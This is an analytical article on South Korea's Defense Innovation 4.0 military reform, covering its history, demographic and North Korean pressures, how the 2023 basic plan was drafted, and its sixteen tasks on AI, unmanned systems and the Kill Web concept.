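# Defense Innovation 4.0: the origins and 2023 basic plan of South Korea's military reform

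## Earlier military reforms and the pressures behind a new one

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense drew up Defense Innovation 4.0, a programme of military reform, in 2022 under President Yoon Suk Yeol and Defence Minister Lee Jong-sup, and published it as a basic plan on 3 March 2023. It aims to use artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems to counter North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles while the number of young men available for conscription falls. South Korean governments had been promising a smaller, better-equipped force since 2005, and the ministry began the new programme by judging the results fairly harshly.

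### Conscription and the reforms of 1988 to 2022

Article 39 of South Korea's constitution gives every citizen a duty of national defence, but the Military Service Act makes service compulsory only for men. The length of service has changed with the security situation. Yang Uk (2025), a defence researcher at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul, traces it from 24 months in 1949 to as many as 48 during the Korean War. It rose again to 36 months in 1968, after a North Korean raid on the presidential residence and the dispatch of troops to Vietnam, then fell in steps to 24 in the early 2000s. It is now 18 months for army conscripts. Elections have also encouraged cuts, since parties promise shorter service to win the votes of young men and their families. An army needs a third more recruits each year at 18 months than at 24 to stay the same size, so each cut has made the forces more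 dependent on the birth rate.

Reform began with the command structure rather than troop numbers. The defence ministry produced the 818 Plan under President Roh Tae-woo and dates it to 1988. Until then, the army chief of staff had commanded the troops and answered only to the president. According to Brookings' *Korean defense reform*, the planners wanted a unified joint command, but the navy and air force resisted because they feared becoming "spare parts" to the army. The compromise gave operational command to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and left administration and training with the separate services. A five-year defence development plan in the 1990s focused on modernisation.

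Troop numbers became central to military reform under Roh Moo-hyun, president from 2003 to 2008. His Defense Reform 2020, announced in 2005, aimed to cut the standing force (all active-duty troops, both conscripts and career soldiers) from about 650,000 to 500,000 by 2020. Conscripts would serve 18 months instead of 24, and career soldiers would make up 40 percent of the force. Better weapons were meant to compensate for the reduction in troops. In 2006 the National Assembly wrote the 500,000 target into the National Defense Reform Act.

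That exchange depended on a fast-growing defence budget and a calmer North Korea, and neither condition was met. Cha Du-hyeogn (2018), in *『국방개혁 2.0』의 의미와 과제* ("The meaning and tasks of Defense Reform 2.0"), writes that the planners counted on the budget growing by about 9 percent a year. Growth never reached that rate. It was 8.8 percent in 2007 and 2008, then dropped to around 2 percent in 2010, the year North Korea sank the corvette Cheonan and shelled Yeonpyeong Island.

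President Lee Myung-bak's government had already raised the troop target to 517,000 in 2009. After the attacks, it drew up the 307 Plan of 2011, a list of 73 tasks that put the immediate threat from the North ahead of more distant contingencies. It also stopped shortening conscripts' service, leaving it at 21 months. A 2012 revision set the troop target at 522,000 by 2022, and Park Geun-hye's 2014 "1430" plan kept that figure.

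Moon Jae-in, president from 2017 to 2022, returned to the target of 500,000 troops. His defence ministry named its programme Defense Reform 2.0 to link it to Roh's, set a 2022 deadline, and this time met the target. Son and Hwang (2023), in *데이터로 보는 병역자원* ("Military manpower in data"), a brief for the National Assembly Library, put the force at 639,000 in 2012 and about 500,000 ten years later. Almost all of the cut came from the army, which shrank from 506,000 to 365,000 while the other services stayed level.

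In September 2022 the ministry, by then under Yoon, conceded in a concept paper, *국방혁신 4.0* ("Defense Innovation 4.0"), that the reforms since 2006 had made a heavy force lighter but had done little to replace quantity with quality, which it called the essence of reform. It attributed this to the gradual reform of every field of defence at once, which it said was too slow to absorb fast-moving technology. In its defence white paper, *2022 국방백서* (2023), the ministry added that planners had assumed a gradually shrinking North Korean threat, and it reported criticism that it had cut units and troops before the replacement weapons existed. The reorganisation and rearmament that were supposed to accompany the cuts will not finish until the late 2020s.

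Some of the white paper's complaints, such as the one about soldiers' mobile phones in barracks, may reflect a new government's incentive to criticise its predecessor. The main criticism has better support. While Moon was still in office, Yang Uk (2020), in *『국방개혁 2.0』의 정예군* ("The elite force of Defense Reform 2.0"), compared the ministry's white papers of 2006 and 2018. He found about 300 more armoured vehicles, 700 more artillery pieces and 40 more missile launchers in 2018, but no fundamental change. He acknowledged that newer models fight better. But the army had received its 36 Apache attack helicopters more than fifteen years late and in half the quantity it first wanted, and its drone and robot unit, founded in 2018, had only begun to develop concepts.

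The turn to AI also predates Yoon. The Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* already listed using new technology to overcome limits on resources as one of the three tenets of Defense Reform 2.0. According to Yang Nak-gyu's *Introduction of AI Unmanned Systems... Gradual Organizational Restructuring*, Moon's defence minister Seo Wook and the senior commanders agreed in July 2021 to bring AI-based unmanned combat systems into service early, create a defence science and technology committee under the minister, and publish a long-range "Defense Vision 2050". The ministry moved its work on AI, drones and robots into its Defense Reform Office, which wrote the concept paper for Yoon's minister a year later. Yang Uk (2022), in *AI 드론봇, 유·무인 복합군으로 미래 위협 막아야* ("AI drone-bots and a manned-unmanned force must stop future threats"), saw the continuity as a good sign, because a programme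 that two rival governments had arrived at might survive the next election.

### The two meanings of "4.0"

The Ministry of National Defense gives "4.0" two meanings. It refers to the "fourth industrial revolution", the ministry's umbrella term for AI, big data, drones, robots and 3D printing. It also marks Defense Innovation as what the ministry counts as the fourth plan since the founding of the armed forces to seek a dramatic change in national defence. The ministry's English page *Defense Innovation 4.0* lists the four as the 818 Plan of 1988, the five-year plan of 1998, the Defense Reform of 2006 and Defense Innovation in 2022.

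Yoon's plan counts as the fourth reform only because the ministry treats everything between 2005 and 2022 as one plan. Cha lists five versions for those years, the original and four revisions, which would make Yoon's plan at least the eighth. Grouping them makes some sense, since each government presented its version as an amendment of Roh Moo-hyun's and all of them worked under the 2006 Act. But the ministry names the same Act as the legal basis of Defense Innovation 4.0, so the new plan legally continues the earlier reforms, though it breaks with them in name and ambition.

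### The shrinking cohort

The ministry's most concrete argument is demographic. Its concept paper put the number of 20-year-old men at 290,000 in 2021, 244,000 in 2030, 227,000 in 2035 and 135,000 in 2040. Most of the fall comes between 2035 and 2040, which the ministry calls the second demographic cliff. The ministry expects a standing force of 350,000 to 365,000 in 2040 if the conscription system stays as it is. The Ministry of National Defense's English page on the need for *Defense Innovation 4.0* gives slightly different rounded figures (257,000 in 2022, 230,000 in 2035 and 130,000 in 2040), which support the same argument.

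These cohort figures are much more reliable than most forecasts that reach two decades ahead, because the men who will turn 20 in 2040 were already toddlers when the ministry wrote. The main uncertainty is how many of them will serve, and for how long.

A rough calculation shows where a figure like 350,000 comes from. It is an illustration and not the ministry's own model. With service of 18 months, one and a half cohorts are in uniform at any moment. In 2022 that made 257,000 × 1.5, or about 385,000 men, if every one of them had served as a conscript. The actual number was about 300,000, because the standing force was 500,000 and career soldiers made up roughly 200,000 of it. So about 78 percent of the possible maximum was serving. The rest were unfit for active duty, served in some other way, or had become career soldiers themselves. Holding that share, the 18 months and the 200,000 career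 soldiers constant gives the following:

| Year | Men aged 20 | Conscripts in service (cohort × 1.5 × 0.78) | With 200,000 career soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 244,000 | about 285,000 | about 485,000 |
| 2035 | 227,000 | about 266,000 | about 466,000 |
| 2040 | 135,000 | about 158,000 | about 358,000 |

The last row falls within the ministry's range. The path to it also resembles the one Yang Uk described in 2025, in which the force stays at around 470,000 for five or six years and falls below 400,000 in 2038.

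The result depends heavily on the share who serve. Asia Economy's *Conscription or Volunteer System* (February 2024) projected that the number of conscripts would drop below 180,000 as early as 2032, which would mean that only about half of the possible maximum was serving by then. Yang Nak-gyu's *Maintaining 500,000 Troops Will Be Difficult from Next Year* (July 2024) attributed the decline partly to a falling rate of qualification for active duty. The assumption about career soldiers is also generous, because they come largely from the same shrinking cohorts and the ministry may not be able to keep recruiting enough of them.

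On the same assumptions, a return to 24 months of service would raise the 2040 force only to about 410,000. Keeping it at 500,000 would require each conscript to serve nearly three years, a term no South Korean government has imposed for decades. The other options are to recruit people whom the present system does not conscript, accept a much smaller force, or use machines for some of the work. The ministry relied mainly on machines, though it also promised to review how large the standing force should be.

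### North Korea in 2022 and the three-axis system

North Korea also faces demographic decline, but its forces are much larger. Yang Uk puts them at about 1.2 million and does not expect them to fall below a million. In 2022, however, the ministry worried more about the North's missiles and nuclear weapons than about its infantry.

According to the white paper, North Korea launched more ballistic missiles in 2022 than in any earlier year. In March it fired a missile of intercontinental range, ending the moratorium on such tests it had declared in 2018. It also repaired a tunnel at the nuclear test site it had blown up in front of observers in 2018. On 8 September it passed a law on nuclear policy that allowed for using nuclear weapons first. On 2 November one of its missiles landed 26 kilometres south of the Northern Limit Line, the de facto sea border, the first to do so since the peninsula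 was divided. In December several small North Korean drones crossed into South Korean airspace. At the end of the month the ruling party called the South an "undoubted enemy" and made the mass production of tactical nuclear weapons a central task for 2023.

The South's military answer is the three-axis system, which ministry texts also call "3K Defense". It predates Yoon's presidency. Park Geun-hye's government developed parts of it, and Moon's had hoped to complete it by 2020.

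- Kill Chain is the pre-emptive axis. If there are clear signs that North Korea is about to use nuclear weapons or missiles, South Korean forces would locate the launchers, command posts and support sites and destroy them before launch.
- Missile defence covers whatever gets into the air. Radars track the incoming missile, and interceptors at different altitudes give the defenders at least two chances to hit it.
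- Massive punishment and retaliation follows a nuclear attack. Heavy missiles, stealth aircraft and special forces would strike the North's war leadership and key facilities.

The ministry sorts these by the kind of deterrence they provide. Kill Chain and missile defence are meant to convince the North Korean leadership that an attack would fail. Retaliation is meant to convince them that they would lose more from an attack than they could gain.

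Kill Chain is the most demanding of the three because it depends on detecting launch preparations in time, and North Korean engineers had spent several years making that harder. They had put missiles on wheeled and tracked vehicles, on trains and on submarine-type launchers. They had also moved towards solid fuel, which removes the visible step of fuelling a missile before launch. Other new missiles manoeuvre in flight to get past interceptors, and the ministry expected the North to fire different types together to confuse the defence. South Korea was still acquiring its own military reconnaissance satellites, its upper-tier interceptor and a system against long-range artillery. The ministry was also developing AI software to combine images from satellites and aircraft quickly enough for commanders to act on them.

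Once North Korea had legalised first use, both sides were planning to strike on warning of the other's attack, which gives each a reason to fear waiting in a crisis. Better sensors would only partly remove this danger. Faster analysis helps if it makes the warning more reliable, but it could make a mistake more likely if it only shortens the time for a decision.

### Rivalry, Ukraine and South Korean technology

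The ministry also gave broader reasons for reform. It said that competition between the United States and China was making the region less stable, and that military powers there were also racing for technological supremacy. It concluded from the war in Ukraine that drones had become ordinary equipment and that space and cyber operations were becoming more important. Yang Uk read the war similarly in 2022, attributing much of the weaker Ukrainian side's success to satellite communications and the disruption of Russian networks, both achieved with American and NATO help. That help matters for a country hoping to repeat Ukraine's success, though South Korea also has the United States as an ally.

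Alongside these pressures, the ministry identified one "opportunity factor", the country's own technology. On its English page, it rated South Korean AI at 87.8 percent of the American level and the competitiveness of the defence industry at 80 percent. Such scores are hard to interpret, and they describe what the country can make rather than what its forces can use. In the concept paper, the ministry acknowledged that civilian firms were ahead of the military in AI, big data and robotics, and wrote that closing the gap would take bold changes to law and procedure.

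## How the plan was drafted, 2022 to 2023

The ministry could not make the legal and procedural changes it wanted by itself, so it spent much of the next year seeking support from the president, the National Assembly and other ministries. The programme had its name before Yoon took office. He won the presidential election in March 2022. His transition committee released a list of 110 "national tasks" a week before his inauguration, on 3 May according to Yang Nak-gyu's *Yoon Administration's First Defense White Paper*.

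Task 103 on the South Korean government's list was to build a strong military based on AI and science by pursuing Defense Innovation 4.0 "at the level of a second founding of the military". The phrase gives the programme the same importance as the creation of the armed forces in 1948. Task 103 was the first of eight tasks on defence and veterans. Task 104 was to dramatically strengthen the country's ability to respond to North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. The new government therefore initially listed military reform and the nuclear threat separately.

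### From national task to concept paper

Lee Jong-sup, Yoon's first defence minister, reported to him on the programme in late July 2022, according to Yang Uk's 2022 article for the Asan Institute. The ministry also set out its policy under Yoon in *6대 국방운영중점 추진계획* ("Plan for six defence management priorities"), which treated reform and the nuclear threat separately. The first priority, military readiness, included the three-axis system. The second, Defense Innovation 4.0, covered AI, unmanned systems, space and cyber operations, force structure and procurement.

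The same document sets out a plan to reorganise the ministry in two stages. The ministry would first turn its Defense Reform Office into a "control tower" for advanced technology, then bring together the functions it needed to improve force augmentation, its term for deciding on, developing and buying weapons. At that point, the ministry still only intended to draw up the basic plan.

Lee had set up a promotion team to work out the details. At its second meeting, on 10 August, the team worked on the goals and content of sixteen projects in five areas, as Yang Nak-gyu reported in *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*. Lee told the meeting that the country could not overcome its difficulties "without a bold structural reform of our defense". He also said that money should go first to the three-axis system and to manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed units operate together with drones and robots.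 The ministry still had to write yearly implementation plans, estimate what the projects would cost and identify the laws that would have to change.

The ministry did not wait for the finished plan to start trials. It chose a pilot unit in each service:

- In the army, part of the 25th Division would combine crewed control vehicles and attack helicopters with unmanned combat vehicles and drones.
- The navy's 5th Flotilla would hunt mines with autonomous underwater devices.
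- The air force's 20th Fighter Wing would test whether fighters could fly in formation with stealthy unmanned aircraft.
- The marines' 1st Division would use obstacle-clearing robots in amphibious landings.

The ministry wanted these trials to show what unmanned equipment the services needed and how to organise units around it. The basic plan was only seven months away, so the trials probably influenced how the services carried it out more than what the ministry wrote in it.

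The September concept paper was the first extended public account of the programme. The ministry presented the eight-page paper as a draft, and would still specify the tasks in each area and "complete" the basic plan. It defined military innovation as a harmony of technology, operating concepts, weapons and organisation. An operating concept describes how forces are meant to fight, and planners derive equipment and units from it. By this definition, buying drones without changing how units fight would not count as innovation.

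The paper also sets three rules for carrying out the programme. The ministry would concentrate on a few areas that needed fundamental change. It would fund its plans so that troops in the field noticed a difference, and test short-term projects in combat experiments. It would also seek agreement within the forces, in the press and in the National Assembly. The final plan kept all three rules. On its implementation page, the Ministry of National Defense added deadlines of 2027 for short-term tasks, 2032 for mid-term tasks and 2040 for long-term tasks. Yoon's single five-year term was due to end in 2027, so even if the programme stayed on schedule, most of it depended on his successors.

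### Seminars, self-assessment and publication

The ministry held three public seminars on the programme in 2022 and planned a defence forum for November. It organised the third, on 26 October, with the National Assembly's defence committee, in the Assembly members' office building. About 300 people came, including leading committee members from the ruling and opposition parties and officials from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the procurement agency, according to Jang Hee-jun's *Responding to North Korea Threats and US-China Rivalry*.

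The subject was research and procurement, where the ministry most needed new legislation. Lee argued that the existing force augmentation system could not bring fast-moving technology into service in time, and that speeding it up required changing the law. The invited researchers went further and proposed new bodies, such as an agency for rapid acquisition. One of them, Ha Tae-jung of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, later joined the presidential committee on defence innovation.

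On 11 January 2023 Lee reported to Yoon again, this time putting the nuclear threat first. He promised "overwhelming" capabilities against the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, better surveillance, an upgraded three-axis system and a joint Strategic Command. Daum News' *Defense minister says South should deal with North through 'power'* listed the command as a new measure, alongside older promises to shoot down drones, but the ministry had already included it in the September concept paper.

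That month the ministry also published a self-evaluation for 2022, in which it graded sixty of its own management tasks on a scale of seven. Overall management of Defense Innovation 4.0, together with the related changes to force structure, got the third-highest grade. The results elsewhere were more awkward:

- Work on a defence vision and a long-term force structure got the lowest grade, which only two other tasks shared. The evaluators saw too little sign of effort on restructuring, and the responsible department had reached 64 percent on an indicator with a target of 70.
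- Fielding the main three-axis weapons on time got the fifth grade, "somewhat unsatisfactory", although Lee had made these weapons a spending priority.
- Procurement reform and support for the defence industry got the top grade. But the achievement that the ministry cited was arms exports, which had risen from $7.25 billion to about $17 billion in a year. Exports on that scale reflect well on the industry, but they do not answer Lee's complaint that South Korea's own forces got new technology too slowly.

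These grades measure how well officials met targets they had largely set themselves, so they are weak evidence about military strength. But they do suggest that the long-term design of the forces lagged behind the rest of the work as the basic plan neared completion.

The ministry published the basic plan on Friday, 3 March 2023. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's military to introduce 'Kill Web' concept* led with the plan's new operating concept for stopping a North Korean missile before launch. An official explained the concept to reporters on condition of anonymity. Lee meanwhile told a meeting of top commanders that the military had to change "completely" to become a strong force ready for combat. The tasks the ministry gave the commanders that day had less to do with AI and included more realistic training against North Korean provocations, an all-weather live-fire range, and higher pay for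 junior officers.

The government did not need a new law for the plan. Article 5 of the 2006 Act already covers a basic plan for defence reform, which comes up for revision every five years, as Asia Economy explained in an account of the earlier reforms.

Yoon's approval is harder to date. He received Lee's reports in July and January, but The Korea Times' article on the publication does not mention when or how he approved the plan. By contrast, the earlier 307 Plan was named after the date President Lee Myung-bak approved it, 7 March 2011, according to Asia Economy's *'Defense Reform 307' Activated One Year After the Cheonan Ship Attack*. In December 2022, Yoon approved a separate mid-term defence plan for building and running the forces from 2023 to 2027.

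### How the five areas changed

The September draft and the final plan have different sets of five areas. The table follows the order of the draft and gives the numbering from the Ministry of National Defense's English page on the final plan.

| Concept paper, September 2022 | Basic plan, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1. Redesign research and development (R&D) and force augmentation | 5. Redesign R&D and force augmentation, now with the work on AI foundations |
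| 2. Expand the science and technology base | No separate area |
| 3. Optimise military structure and defence management | 4. Reform military structure, education and training |
| 4. Develop new military strategy and operating concepts | 2. Develop military strategy and operating concepts |
| 5. Secure core advanced forces, including the three-axis system and a Strategic Command | 3. Secure AI-based core advanced forces |
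| Part of area 5 | 1. Strengthen capabilities against North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles, including a Strategic Command |

The biggest change was in the priority given to the nuclear threat. The concept paper listed strengthening the three-axis system as one of three headings under the fifth area, alongside manned-unmanned combat systems and forces for space, cyber and electromagnetic operations. The ministry's formal definition of Defense Innovation 4.0 at that time did not mention North Korea. The definition on its English page now starts with the capability to counter North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles, followed by the other four areas.

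The science and technology base moved the other way. In the draft it was a separate area, covering AI and digital systems across defence, the infrastructure for unmanned systems, and technological cooperation with the United States. Research and procurement dropped from first place to last. The order of the middle areas seems to have mattered less, since the contents list of the ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* brochure puts military structure ahead of advanced forces.

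The ministry's pages on the final plan don't explain the rearrangement, and it is unclear when the ministry decided on it. In his foreword to the 2022 white paper, dated February 2023, Lee summarised Defense Innovation 4.0 as strategy and operating concepts, AI-aided forces, structure and training, and then R&D and force augmentation. These are the last four areas of the final plan, in the same order. He covered North Korea's missiles under a different priority, the "all-around defense posture", much as the government had put the two subjects in separate national tasks. But the foreword is a short summary, and the full draft may already have included the nuclear area.

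The new order changed the programme's public description more than its contents. The ministry had introduced the programme as a way to build an AI-based military, but now presented it primarily as an answer to North Korea's nuclear weapons. The draft had already included the three-axis system and the Strategic Command, and Lee had asked for priority funding for the three-axis system in August, when it did not yet have its own area. The number of tasks stayed at sixteen.

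### The presidential committee

The idea of a committee under the president also predated the plan. In June 2022 a contributor to Asia Economy expected a joint public-private commission on Defense Innovation 4.0 within the year (*Time to Establish Governance for the Defense Industry*). The Cabinet approved the decree for the committee in December. The committee first met on 11 May 2023, more than two months after the ministry published the basic plan.

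Accounts of the committee's powers differ slightly. The Korea Times' *Korea to create presidential defense innovation committee* listed its tasks as formulating innovation plans, helping ministries and the private sector work together, and securing budgets. Asia Economy's *Yoon Emphasizes Combat-Ready Strong Military* described an advisory committee that would review plans, coordination between ministries, changes to the law and funding. The second description fits the dates better, since a committee that had not yet met could hardly have formulated the basic plan.

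The Act of 2006 already provided for a National Defense Reform Committee, so Yoon's government most likely wanted the president's authority behind the plan, not just another place to discuss reform. A defence minister cannot order the finance ministry to find money or the science ministry to share its programmes, and the plan needed both. For example, the defence ministry was counting on the science ministry's help to give soldiers digital training. Growth in total government spending was also slowing, from 8.9 percent in 2022 to 5.1 percent in 2023, according to the defence ministry's self-evaluation. Growth in defence spending rose from 3.4 to 4.4 percent, but that was only about half the rate assumed in Roh Moo-hyun's reform.

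In 2010 Lee Myung-bak had set a precedent for moving reform closer to the president by putting an existing defence reform committee directly under his office. The committee's work became the basis of the 307 Plan. Kim (2023) reported in *Yoon calls for 'massive' military upgrades at defense committee launch* that Yoon pointed to an American model, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had chaired. The main difference is that Schmidt was an outsider advising the Pentagon, while Yoon chaired the committee that was to advise him.

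The committee had eleven members. Besides Yoon, they were the defence minister, the director of the National Security Office, who is the president's security adviser, and eight civilians whom Yoon appointed. Four of the civilians were military experts: the former defence minister Kim Kwan-jin and retired senior officers from the army, navy and air force. The other four came from science and technology:

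- Kim Seung-joo, a professor of cyber defence at Korea University
- Kim In-ho, a former head of the state's Agency for Defense Development
- Lee Seung-seop, a mechanical engineer at the technology university KAIST
- Ha Tae-jung, from the October seminar

Yoon made Kim Kwan-jin the committee's vice chairman, a disputed choice because of a criminal case against Kim over political meddling. Jung called Kim the committee's de facto chief in *'Soldier most feared by North Korea' returns to military*.

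The eleven did not include the finance or science minister, although coordination with other ministries was one of the committee's main purposes. The committee would have to rely on Yoon to get those ministries to cooperate. Yoon's authority was also limited because, while the Cabinet could create the committee by decree, budgets and new laws had to pass the National Assembly, where the opposition held a majority.

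At the first meeting Yoon repeated the transition team's language and called for change equivalent to a "second founding" of the military. He wanted surveillance of all of North Korea, more precise and powerful strike weapons, layered air defences, and laws that would let the forces adopt civilian technology faster. He also asked the members to prepare measures for the Strategic Command. He said the government was still "considering" the command, though the ministry's basic plan, published in March, already included its creation.

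## The five focus areas and sixteen tasks

The ministry divided the basic plan's five focus areas into sixteen numbered tasks. Its English pages describe most of the tasks in a few lines and list the rest by title only. Its other documents from 2022 and 2023 contain much of the missing detail.

| Focus area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Nuclear weapons and missiles | 1. Readiness to operate the three-axis system; 2. Equipment for it; 3. Strategic Command |
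| 2. Strategy and operating concepts | 4. Military strategy; 5. Operating concepts based on new technology |
| 3. Advanced forces | 6. Manned-unmanned teaming; 7. Space, cyber and electromagnetic operations; 8. Joint command and control |
| 4. Structure and training | 9. Military structure; 10. Training with simulators and instruments; 11. Reserves; 12. Science and technology specialists |
| 5. Research, procurement and AI | 13. Open research and development; 14. Force augmentation; 15. AI foundations; 16. Reorganisation |

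### Countering nuclear weapons and missiles

The Ministry of National Defense split its work on the three-axis system into operations (task 1) and equipment (task 2). Under task 1 it would write operation plans, develop procedures for carrying them out, run exercises and train more specialists. This work probably matters as much as the weapons, because a mobile launcher may be in the open only briefly, and a faster missile is little help unless it is already settled who may order the strike.

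Task 2 promised "overwhelming" capability through better surveillance, layered missile defence and heavier retaliation. Much of the equipment was in the mid-term defence plan that the ministry had announced in December 2022. Naval News' *South Korea unveils 2023-2027 mid-term defense plan* lists the main purchases:

- For Kill Chain, 20 F-35A stealth fighters, tactical ground-launched missiles, drones and 3,600-ton submarines armed with ballistic missiles.
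- For missile defence, early-warning radars, 8,000-ton Aegis destroyers and an improved version of the L-SAM interceptor that reaches higher altitudes.
- For retaliation, surveillance satellites and more powerful ballistic missiles with heavier conventional warheads.

These are mostly conventional purchases, and South Korea would probably have made many of them without Defense Innovation 4.0. In its 2022 policy plan, the Ministry of National Defense listed the fighter programme, the submarines and the tactical missiles under military readiness, a priority separate from the reform.

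The newer part of task 2, which the ministry calls "intelligent 3K Defense", would add space, cyber and electromagnetic operations to the three axes, along with an "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system". The ministry's English page does not explain that system further. A fifteen-year research plan published two months later, the Ministry of National Defense's *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037* (2023) ("Basic plan for defence science and technology innovation"), is more specific. It describes AI that would combine data from many sensors to find, identify and track targets, then propose a course of action to the commander.

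Task 3 is the Strategic Command, which the Ministry of National Defense planned to create in 2024 by expanding its Nuclear and WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Response Center. According to Shephard Media's *South Korea plans to set up a strategic command*, the ministry had told Yoon of the idea on 6 July 2022. The command would come under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, bring together the separate services' strategic weapons, and have authority to strike targets or intercept missiles. Asia Economy's *Military*, from February 2023, listed F-35 fighters, submarines and space forces among the assets the command would control.

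A single commander could choose whichever of these weapons was best placed to hit a target. But the navy and air force, which had resisted a unified command in the 1980s, would have to accept joint control of some of their most valuable equipment.

### Strategy, operating concepts and the Kill Web

Under task 4, the ministry would reassess the threats from North Korea and neighbouring countries and write a military strategy that took account of them and of new technology. Under task 5, it would turn that strategy into concepts for "all-domain" operations, which combine land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. The Korea Times quoted the aim as "winning a war with minimum casualties in the shortest span of time". The services had very similar aims in their own papers on future operations, so this one committed them to little that was new.

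A ministry official told reporters that Kill Chain runs in one direction, step by step. The Kill Web adds cyber operations and electronic warfare, and lets officers in the field change their initial target as the situation develops.

In a hypothetical case, a satellite detects a mobile launcher leaving a tunnel, and other intelligence suggests that its crew is about to fire a nuclear-armed missile.

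In a strictly linear Kill Chain, analysts identify the launcher, a commander decides to attack, a headquarters assigns a ground-launched missile, and its crew fires at the reported position. Each step starts only after the previous one is finished. If the launcher drives behind a ridge after the headquarters assigns the missile, the missile hits an empty road and the analysts have to start again.

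Under the Kill Web, while the commander prepares the strike, a cyber unit tries to disrupt the launcher's control system, an electronic warfare unit jams the radio link that carries the order to fire, and a drone follows the launcher. When the launcher moves, an officer in the field redirects the attack to its new position or gives the target to an F-35 already in the air. If the launcher gets back into its tunnel, the officer can attack the entrance instead. If the missile still launches, missile defence takes over. Asia Economy mentions that a cyber unit might also interfere with the missile's programs in flight.

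The official stressed that the ministry would use the Kill Web to carry out Kill Chain "more effectively", not to replace it. By May the ministry had widened the idea, saying in a footnote to its research plan that it would apply the Kill Web to the operating concept of all three axes.

In the example, the Kill Web helps most after someone has found the launcher. It helps much less with finding the launcher or judging whether the crew intends to fire. The cyber attack is the least certain part. It needs a way into a North Korean military system, probably one that South Korean specialists found long before the crisis, and a commander may be unable to tell whether it worked. With a nuclear missile on the launcher, most commanders would presumably order the strike anyway.

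### Advanced forces and the stages of autonomy

The officer in the example can switch from a ground-launched missile to an aircraft only if the army and air force share the same information about the battle. Task 8, a "Joint All-Domain Command and Control" system, is meant to provide this. The Ministry of National Defense took the name from an American programme. The Kill Web depends heavily on this system, but the ministry's English page gives only the task's title.

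Task 7 covers the newer domains. The ministry would write operating concepts for space and the electromagnetic spectrum, along with a joint procedure for cyber operations. It would also field a radar system to watch objects in space, a system to collect information on the electromagnetic spectrum, and a system to manage cyber warfare.

Task 6, manned-unmanned teaming, has three stages. Units would first rely on remote control, then test automated systems, and finally expand semi-automated systems and move to full automation. The ministry gives no years for these stages in the basic plan. In its 2022 policy plan, however, the Ministry of National Defense had tied manned-unmanned teaming to a dated scheme for military AI as a whole:

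| Stage | Period | What the AI does | Main use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early autonomy | To 2023 | Recognises | Surveillance and reconnaissance | Combining images from several sources; guarding the front line and coast |
| Semi-autonomy | To 2027 | Recognises and judges | Combat systems | Unmanned combat vehicles and boats working with crewed units |
| Full autonomy | From 2028 | Recognises, judges and decides | Command and control | Decision support for commanders; an AI-based combat network |

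The order makes sense as a way of managing risk. If software misreads a camera image, a soldier can look at it again, but an error in command and control could misdirect many units at once. The label "full autonomy" is harder to interpret, because the ministry's example for that stage is a system that supports a commander's decision rather than making it.

In its 2023 research plan, the Ministry of National Defense expected intelligent detection systems within five years, but AI-based decision support and fully autonomous missions by unmanned systems only after more than fifteen, in 2038 or later. The two documents do not strictly conflict, since "from 2028" has no end date, but 2028 is at best the start of a long effort.

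The ministry planned to learn from the trial units it had chosen in each service in 2022. The army's trial unit, the 70th Brigade of the 25th Division, was already testing whether unmanned vehicles and drones gave a force more attacking power and a better chance of survival.

After each trial, the ministry would identify what the units needed, correct the faults, validate the result and extend it to other units, adapting it to the service. It also planned a test site where the military and private firms could try out drones and robots.

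Task 6 also covers guard duty. The ministry would demonstrate an unmanned security system at the general outposts, the line of guard positions near the border with North Korea, and then expand it. The Korea Times reported that, under the basic plan, a mix of crewed and unmanned equipment would also protect major bases and coastal units. Guard duty is a natural place to start because it takes many soldiers and consists largely of watching.

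### Human control of weapons

The Ministry of National Defense set no rule on who decides to shoot when a guard system recognises an intruder, either in its English pages on the sixteen tasks or in the concept paper of September 2022. It did not say that a person must approve each attack, nor did it list decisions that software may never make. The ministry wrote in the concept paper that people are in the end the agents of war and that technology has to develop in harmony with the human element, but an officer could not use this general principle to decide whether a particular drone may fire by itself.

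In its research plan, the Ministry of National Defense describes its AI for command as a tool that analyses the battlefield and suggests the best option, leaving the decision to the commander. It also lists "explainable AI" as a focus, which would help a commander check the advice. But the ministry forecasts that operators will go from intervening in unmanned missions to supervising them, and will eventually be excluded. It presents this as a technological trend and does not adopt it as a rule for using weapons. Still, it was planning research on the assumption that machines could eventually do without an operator.

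Press coverage was less careful about the distinction. KED Global's *S.Korea to raise R&D's share of defense budget to 10%* (2023) described a planned AI command system that would analyse the battlefield "and even issue commands", while the ministry described the same field of technology only as supporting the commander.

The missing rule matters most for the "AI-based decision and unmanned strike system" in task 2. Kill Chain involves attacking first, based on a judgement about what the other side is about to do. If software recommends the strike and an unmanned system carries it out, a human may have little time to question the recommendation. Under task 15, the ministry would create a "legal and institutional basis" for defence AI, which could include such a rule, but the ministry did not describe what that basis would contain.

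The Ministry of National Defense says prominently on its implementation page that it carries out the innovation around "humans", and the next sentence is about better service conditions for soldiers and a more modern military culture. In its 2022 policy plan, the ministry had already promised that by 2025 a sergeant's monthly pay and a state-supported savings scheme would together come to about 2 million won. It also promised barracks rooms for two to four people with their own bathrooms, and more phone time for conscripts.

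### Structure and training

Under task 9, the Ministry of National Defense would design units around manned-unmanned teaming and robots, and adapt the command structure to all-domain operations and the future of combined defence with the United States. It would organise equipment as a "high-low mix", with a few advanced, expensive weapons working alongside a larger number of cheaper ones. The 2022 policy plan also included more joint units and a higher share of career soldiers.

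The same task requires the Ministry of National Defense to "estimate the scale of future standing forces". So the ministry announced the reform without saying how many troop positions machines would replace. It had forecast how many people would be available in 2040, but task 9 had to establish how many the forces would need. The ministry's page of expected effects nonetheless says that the new structure will "resolve" the manpower shortage. Nobody could test that claim against the plan because it set no target for the size of the force.

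Tasks 10 to 12 concern training and the reserves. The ministry would build virtual simulators and instrumented training sites where soldiers practise tactics and learn to use their equipment. The reserves, which become more important as the active force shrinks, would get a new unit structure, new equipment and similar training.

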